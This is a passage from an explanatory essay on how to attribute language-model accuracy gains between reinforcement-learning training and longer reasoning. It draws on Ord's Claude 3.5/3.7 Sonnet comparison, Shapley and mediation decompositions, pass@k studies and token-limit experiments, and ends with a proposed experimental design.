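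Straight lines may also mislead over such long ranges. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to RL training runs totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It found that methods differ in both the highest accuracy they can reach and how efficiently they use compute. Near a method's ceiling, more RL training adds almost nothing, so no fixed rate of exchange can hold there.

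*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared S-shaped and straight-line formulas and found that both fitted the data well. The formulas' predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but less consistent for coding and planning. The o3 chart supports Ord here because it covers a 10,000-fold range directly, but only for one company's models on one kind of mathematics problem.

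Epoch AI agreed with much of the rest, including that extra inference is often more efficient than extra RL training for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning. It added that RL training also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, though largely by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs. The rate of exchange is undefined for those tasks, because extra reasoning could not have replaced the training.

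Its other main objection was that the cost of longer reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although it warned that benchmarks may make small, cheap models look better than they are.

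Falling costs weaken the practical conclusion Ord drew from his split of the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, though they don't change the split itself. One way to reduce costs is to train a smaller model to imitate long solutions written by a strong model. Training can then give a later model an improvement that first required longer reasoning, and in a new comparison that improvement would count as a gain from training.

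### Longer answers to larger tasks

Models may also write more because people give them larger tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Redwood Research argued that this shouldn't count as inference scaling. Suppose an AI system does a one-hour task for $3 that would cost $100 if a person did it, and a later system does a ten-hour task for $30 that would cost $1,000. The cost has grown tenfold, but in both cases the AI costs 3 percent as much as the person. Redwood Research would count a gain as inference scaling only if it came from raising that percentage.

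The post suggested that most progress in 2025 probably came from handling larger tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence for it. A reader suggested testing it by comparing how fast inference costs and task lengths are doubling.

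This argument doesn't apply to Ord's division of the gain between the two Claude models, because both answered the same questions, even though 3.7 Sonnet wrote up to 30 times as much. But it does apply to attempts to extend his conclusion to AI agents, whose tasks have been getting longer.

### Newer models

All the shares above describe early reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model, and developers at that time used much less compute for RL than for pre-training. Ord thought it more important to know what happens between later generations of reasoning models, but outsiders rarely have access to both a leading model and the version it was trained from. Researchers can get both for small open models, and experiments on these in 2026 show that either RL training or longer reasoning can reduce performance.

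*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without their thinking mode, under the same limit on total tokens. On two sets of math problems, the models did at least as well without thinking at every limit up to 2,048 tokens. On harder tasks, thinking started to help only at higher limits.

A long chain of reasoning can use up the tokens needed for the answer. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time when it finishes and 10 percent of the time when the token limit cuts it off. If it finishes only 40 percent of its attempts, its accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 10 = 44 percent. A model that answers immediately could easily do better. With a higher limit, more attempts finish, and the model that reasons at length can do better instead.

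Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found a similar reversal in the effect of RL training. They gave further RL training to three small models that could already reason at length, then tested them with different token limits. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt.

| Token limit in the test | Before further RL | After further RL | Effect of RL (points) |
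|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22 |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41 |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22 |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | −9 |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22 |

RL training would appear to help a lot if the model were tested only at 8,000 tokens, but to do harm if it were tested only at 64,000. The same reversal occurred in all 18 main training runs on mathematics, which covered three models with two training limits each.

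During training, an attempt that reached the token limit without an answer earned no reward, so the models learned to reason briefly. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the original Qwen model used about 27,000 on average, while the versions trained with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 used about 5,000 and 6,000. RL training made reasoning shorter in these models, whereas Ord credited it with enabling 3.7 Sonnet to reason for longer.

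Part of the gain at low token limits came from finishing in time. With an 8,000-token limit, the original model ran out of tokens on 95 percent of its AIME attempts. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted it at 4,000 tokens and made it answer from its unfinished reasoning, its accuracy rose by 9 points on AIME and 56 on GPQA Diamond, without further training. Making the version trained at 4,000 tokens continue reasoning didn't improve its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit.

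These losses depend on the training problems and the task, so they are not an inevitable result of RL training. They were smaller when the researchers trained the model on easier problems, which it could usually finish within the limit, but its gain at 8,000 tokens was smaller too. On GPQA Diamond, the version trained at 8,000 tokens scored only 2 points below the original at the highest limit and used less than half as many tokens. A developer who cares about the cost of each answer might well consider that an improvement.

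The length of reasoning during training can also matter separately from its length in use. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics with different token limits, then tested them all with a limit of 4,096. The results followed the same pattern as when each model's test limit matched its training limit, so the pattern came mainly from the training. Longer reasoning during training is a one-time expense for the developer, but a split between "RL training" and "reasoning length" could assign its benefits to either.

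## What must be measured to compare RL training with reasoning length

Ord's split of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fills only three of the four cells in the two-by-two table. On MATH level 5, RL training added 6 percentage points to answers as short as 3.5 Sonnet's, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. Ord had no figure for how much 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from reasoning that long without the training. If we call this unknown gain x, the table looks like this, in percentage points above 3.5 Sonnet's score:

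| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Before RL training** | 0 | x |
| **After RL training** | 6 | 34 |

Ord credits longer reasoning with 82 percent of the gain, or 28 of the 34 points, by counting it after RL training. If we count length first, it gets x points and RL training gets the other 34 − x. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving length (x + 28)/2 points. The shares below are calculated from Ord's figures, but he did not publish them himself.

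| x | Length's share, counted second | Length's share, counted first | Length's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0% | 41% |
| 6 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 14 | 82% | 41% | 62% |
| 28 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The interaction is 34 − 6 − x, or 28 − x, so the order matters unless x is 28. If x is below 6, the Shapley value gives RL training the larger share, which reverses Ord's ranking. The value of x could even be negative, if extra reasoning led the model to abandon correct answers.

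### RL training makes reasoning longer

The table presents training and length as separate causes, but RL training also made the reasoning longer. Length is therefore a mediator of training's effect, like capital that grows because technology improves.

This makes it hard to learn much from a single training run. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared successive versions of a model during RL training on programming problems, and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average reasoning length. Longer reasoning may have caused the improvement, or training may have both improved the reasoning and lengthened it. Each version had more training and longer average reasoning than the one before, so we can't separate their effects using these results.

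Epidemiologists have a formula for causes that both produce a mediator and interact with it. It divides the total effect of a cause into four parts. Let M₀ be 1 if the model would reason at length without RL training and 0 if it wouldn't, let M₁ be the same for the trained model, and let I be the interaction. Then

effect of RL training = (v10 − v00) + I × M₀ + I × (M₁ − M₀) + (v01 − v00) × (M₁ − M₀).

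For the two Claude models, M₀ is 0 and M₁ is 1, so the four parts are

- **6 points** that RL training adds without any extra length
- **0 points** from training making better use of long reasoning that the model would have done anyway
- **28 − x points** that require both the training and the extra length it produces
- **x points** that the extra length would add even without the training

These add up to the whole gain of 34 points. If 3.5 Sonnet would have kept giving short answers without RL training, then RL training caused all 34 points, and 28 of them also depend on longer reasoning. It can therefore be true both that training caused the entire gain and that most of the gain came through length.

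Estimating these parts requires experiments that set the length of reasoning. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones would be misleading, because models tend to write more on harder problems. The long answers could then be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped.

To try to trace how RL training produces its gain, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent, while its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. But the original model already scored 74 percent with thinking mode on. When they amplified the changes that training had made to the model's weights, its accuracy without thinking mode reached at most 72 percent, slightly below the original model's score with thinking mode on.

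They also looked for the part of the model's internal activity that differs most between the two modes. Resetting this part of the trained model to its original values removed 75 percent of the gain from RL. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reviving a way of reasoning the model already had.

That 75 percent, however, is the amount lost when one part of the change is missing and the rest is in place, so it counts that part last and is not a share. Zhu and colleagues also did the opposite swap. They gave the original model the trained model's values, and this transferred a considerable fraction of the gain. The part they swapped also covers more than length, since the thinking mode includes habits such as checking and revising.

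### Making a model reason for longer without training it

The most direct way to estimate x is to make the model keep reasoning. Each time it tries to stop, the experimenter deletes the end marker and adds a word such as "Wait". *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a new token and used RL to adjust only the numbers in the model that represent that token. Where "Wait" improved accuracy, the new token improved it more.

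This comes close to adding length alone, but the model must already mark the end of its thinking, so it has had some training in reasoning. Two ways of prolonging the reasoning gave different gains, so x also depends on how one lengthens it.

Forcing a model to continue may also add little length. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, then forced it to continue up to four times per answer. It wrote only about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens, so its AIME answers were still far shorter than the original model's. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on science questions and 5 points on programming problems, but did not rise on AIME.

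In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered a base model with signals from its RL-trained counterpart. Both models read the same text and predict the next token. If they agree, the system writes that token. Otherwise, a classifier uses the trained model's activations to identify a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The system then adds a vector for that type of step to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

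Steering only 5 to 12 percent of tokens this way closed an average of 76 percent of the gap between the base models and their RL-trained counterparts. For the largest pair, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, compared with 97.2 for the trained model. On harder problems it rose from 61.1 to 81.8 percent, compared with 95.8. When steered in random directions instead, the two models tested did worse than without steering.

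Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already knows. Steering closed only about a tenth of the gap for models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, which suggests that imitation teaches something else.

We can't determine x from this result, because the steered model still depends on the trained one to determine when each kind of reasoning is needed. If that timing is what RL teaches, the 76 percent already includes RL's contribution. All the models were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

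It is also unclear how easily steering works in base models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that made the corresponding reasoning model reconsider its earlier steps. Adding the same direction to the base model had no such effect. Venhoff and colleagues optimized their directions to change the base model's output, which may explain why theirs worked.

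### Many attempts instead of one long one

A developer can also use more tokens by having the model try a problem many times. Thirty attempts of 1,000 tokens each use as many as one attempt of 30,000, but the later attempts can't build on the earlier ones, and someone has to choose among the answers.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts. In 256 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. A reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, can then pick out the correct answer. A vote among the attempts would almost certainly fail if the model gives some wrong answer much more often. With the same model and the same number of tokens, x could therefore be large with a checker and zero with a vote.

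*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare models before and after RL training. Their math experiments covered Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They also tested programming and questions about images.

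The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, Yue and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent with one attempt, but lowered the fraction solved at least once in 256 attempts. They concluded that RL made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

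One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has about a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard grade-school problems it answered correctly, and for 5 of 6 such problems on AIME.

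*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. By this measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model generally kept its lead over its base model as the number of attempts grew, although it showed no improvement on Minerva. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen fraction of its attempts. This is a better measure for someone who has no way to check answers, but it doesn't test whether the base model can find a solution at all, which was the question Yue and colleagues asked.

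*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the curves really cross, requiring statistical evidence both that the RL-trained model led at first and that it later fell behind. Of nine public RL-trained models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Four of the nine were among Yue and colleagues' main examples.

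The token limit mattered a great deal. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a small RL-trained math model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 31 percent of attempts and DeepScaleR in 12 percent, and the curves didn't cross within 64 attempts. At 32,000 tokens, these figures fell to 6 percent and less than 1 percent, and there was good evidence that the curves crossed.

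Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the higher limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at some point between 11 and 63 attempts. Two with 7 billion showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. Yang also did four RL runs starting from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained versions fell behind it at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. The crossing therefore occurs in some small models, but it isn't an inevitable result of RL training.

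Yang traced the losses to a small share of problems. For example, one base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After RL training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. RL generally made hard problems easier, but on 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise found that the average hid both gains and losses. Some problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL training, but more problems stopped being solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), by contrast, argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains.

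Both could be right, because failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. RL could make that rare solution common, and the problem would then seem newly solvable.

Outside help can avoid the trade-off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond a model's limit, then RL. This improved results with both 1 and 256 attempts. Some of the credit belongs to the teacher, so a study of this kind would need to include the teacher in its table as a third cause.

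Where the curves do cross, neither model is better at every budget, just as neither genotype is better at every temperature when norms of reaction cross. The RL-trained model is the better choice for someone who can make only one attempt, but the base model may do better with hundreds of attempts and a reliable checker.

### Experiments that vary both causes

Zavidnyi and colleagues varied both RL training and the token limit, so their results fill all four cells. These are the AIME scores for the version of Qwen3.5-4B that they trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

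| | 4,000-token limit | 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Before further RL** | 0.3% | 78.8% |
| **After further RL** | 22.7% | 56.5% |

The total gain from the first cell to the last is 56.2 points, and the interaction is −44.7. RL training adds 22.4 points if we count it first and subtracts 22.3 if we count it second. Its Shapley value, the average of these two figures, is almost zero. A developer who saw only the Shapley value might conclude that RL made no difference, even though training changed accuracy by more than 20 points at both limits.

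RL's Shapley share is 29 percent in log-odds instead of zero. The 29 percent is imprecise because the 0.3 percent in the table comes from only about three correct answers in 960 attempts. But no change of scale can remove the reversal, because a higher accuracy is also higher in log-odds.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also investigated what causes the reversal. The standard method gives the model no reward when it runs out of tokens. When they instead made the model answer at the token limit during training, it scored only 1.6 points below the original model at 64,000 tokens. But it also scored 2.2 points below the original at 8,000 tokens, where the standard method had produced a gain of 41 points.

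They produced a similar drop in accuracy without RL. They cut off the model's long solutions at about 4,000 tokens, made it answer, and trained it to imitate the attempts that were still correct. Its accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell by 38 points. When they instead trained it on correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 4 points. The negative interaction therefore seems to come from training on reasoning cut short by a token limit, rather than from RL itself.

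Other ways of training may not produce a reversal. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model to follow a token budget chosen by the user, first on examples and then with RL. The final model beat the version trained only on examples at every budget tested.

We can't determine x for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from these results. The Qwen model could already reason at length before the RL training in question, so its table shows the effect of further RL on a reasoning model. The interaction for Claude could well be positive if 3.5 Sonnet would have gained little from long reasoning without RL.

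### A full experiment

A full experiment would save copies of one base model before RL training and after, say, 1, 10 and 100 units of RL compute. Each copy would attempt the same problems with token limits ranging from 1,000 to 64,000. The experimenters would also repeat the training with different token limits, because otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of more RL from the effect of the limit used in training.

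Testing many token limits need not take much more compute than testing only the highest one. If the model isn't given its limit, the first 8,000 tokens of a longer attempt are the same as it would have written under an 8,000-token limit. One set of attempts at 64,000 tokens can therefore provide the results for every lower limit.

Experimenters should record both the token limit and the number of tokens the model writes, since the two can differ, along with how often the model runs out of tokens. They should also make it answer from its unfinished reasoning, as Zavidnyi and colleagues did, to see how much of a gain comes from finishing in time. Forced continuation and repeated attempts use more tokens in different ways, so they need separate columns. Results for repeated attempts should distinguish answers chosen by voting from answers chosen by a checker.

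The test should use many problems, all new to every version of the model. Yang found that adding problems improves precision far more than adding attempts at the same ones. Even with 60 AIME problems and 16 attempts at each, many of Zavidnyi and colleagues' scores had 95 percent confidence intervals of about plus or minus 10 points. Repeating the training would also show how much the results vary by chance.

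The results should be in both percentage points and log-odds. Suppose RL training raises accuracy from 50 to 80 percent with short reasoning and from 90 to 97.3 percent with long reasoning. The gains are 30 points and 7.3 points, but in both cases training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. An interaction that appears only in percentage points may exist just because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

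Ord thought people inside the leading AI companies could easily separate the two kinds of gain, because they have the models from before and after RL training.

### Which measurement answers which question

A developer choosing between more RL training and longer reasoning needs to know how much extra reasoning would now improve accuracy as much as a given amount of further RL, and what each would cost. The developer doesn't need to know what share of past gains came from each. Suppose another round of RL costs $1 million and improves accuracy as much as longer reasoning that costs an extra cent per answer. RL is then cheaper only if the model will produce more than 100 million answers.

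Falling prices favour longer reasoning over RL training. If the number of answers per year stays the same and the extra cost per answer falls tenfold each year (the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate), the extra cost for all later years combined is only a ninth of the first year's.

Developers planning a new model must also decide how to divide compute between pre-training and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula for the combined effect of the two and used it to compare 400 ways of dividing each compute budget. The best share for RL increased with the budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that the best model size and amount of training text also change when developers account for how many attempts the model will make at each problem. Both papers rely on fitted formulas, so their results are less certain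 for budgets far beyond those tested.

To find out how much accuracy it would lose under a token limit, a company should test the model it plans to use with and without the limit. By Ord's estimate, limiting 3.7 Sonnet to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers would lower its score on MATH level 5 by 28 points, whatever x is. But the loss depends on whether the company can change models. Lowering the limit for the original Qwen model from 64,000 to 8,000 tokens reduces its AIME accuracy from 78.8 to 9.2 percent. If the company switches to the version trained for 8,000 tokens, accuracy falls only to 50.4 percent, a loss of 28 points instead of 70.

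How much of a past gain RL training caused depends on what would have happened without it. If 3.5 Sonnet had continued to give short answers, the whole 34-point gain on MATH would have disappeared. If its developers had found another way to make it reason at length, only 34 − x points would have disappeared. Neither calculation requires a rule for dividing credit. Calculating shares that add up to one requires knowing x and, unless x is 28, choosing how to divide the 28 − x points that depend on both causes.
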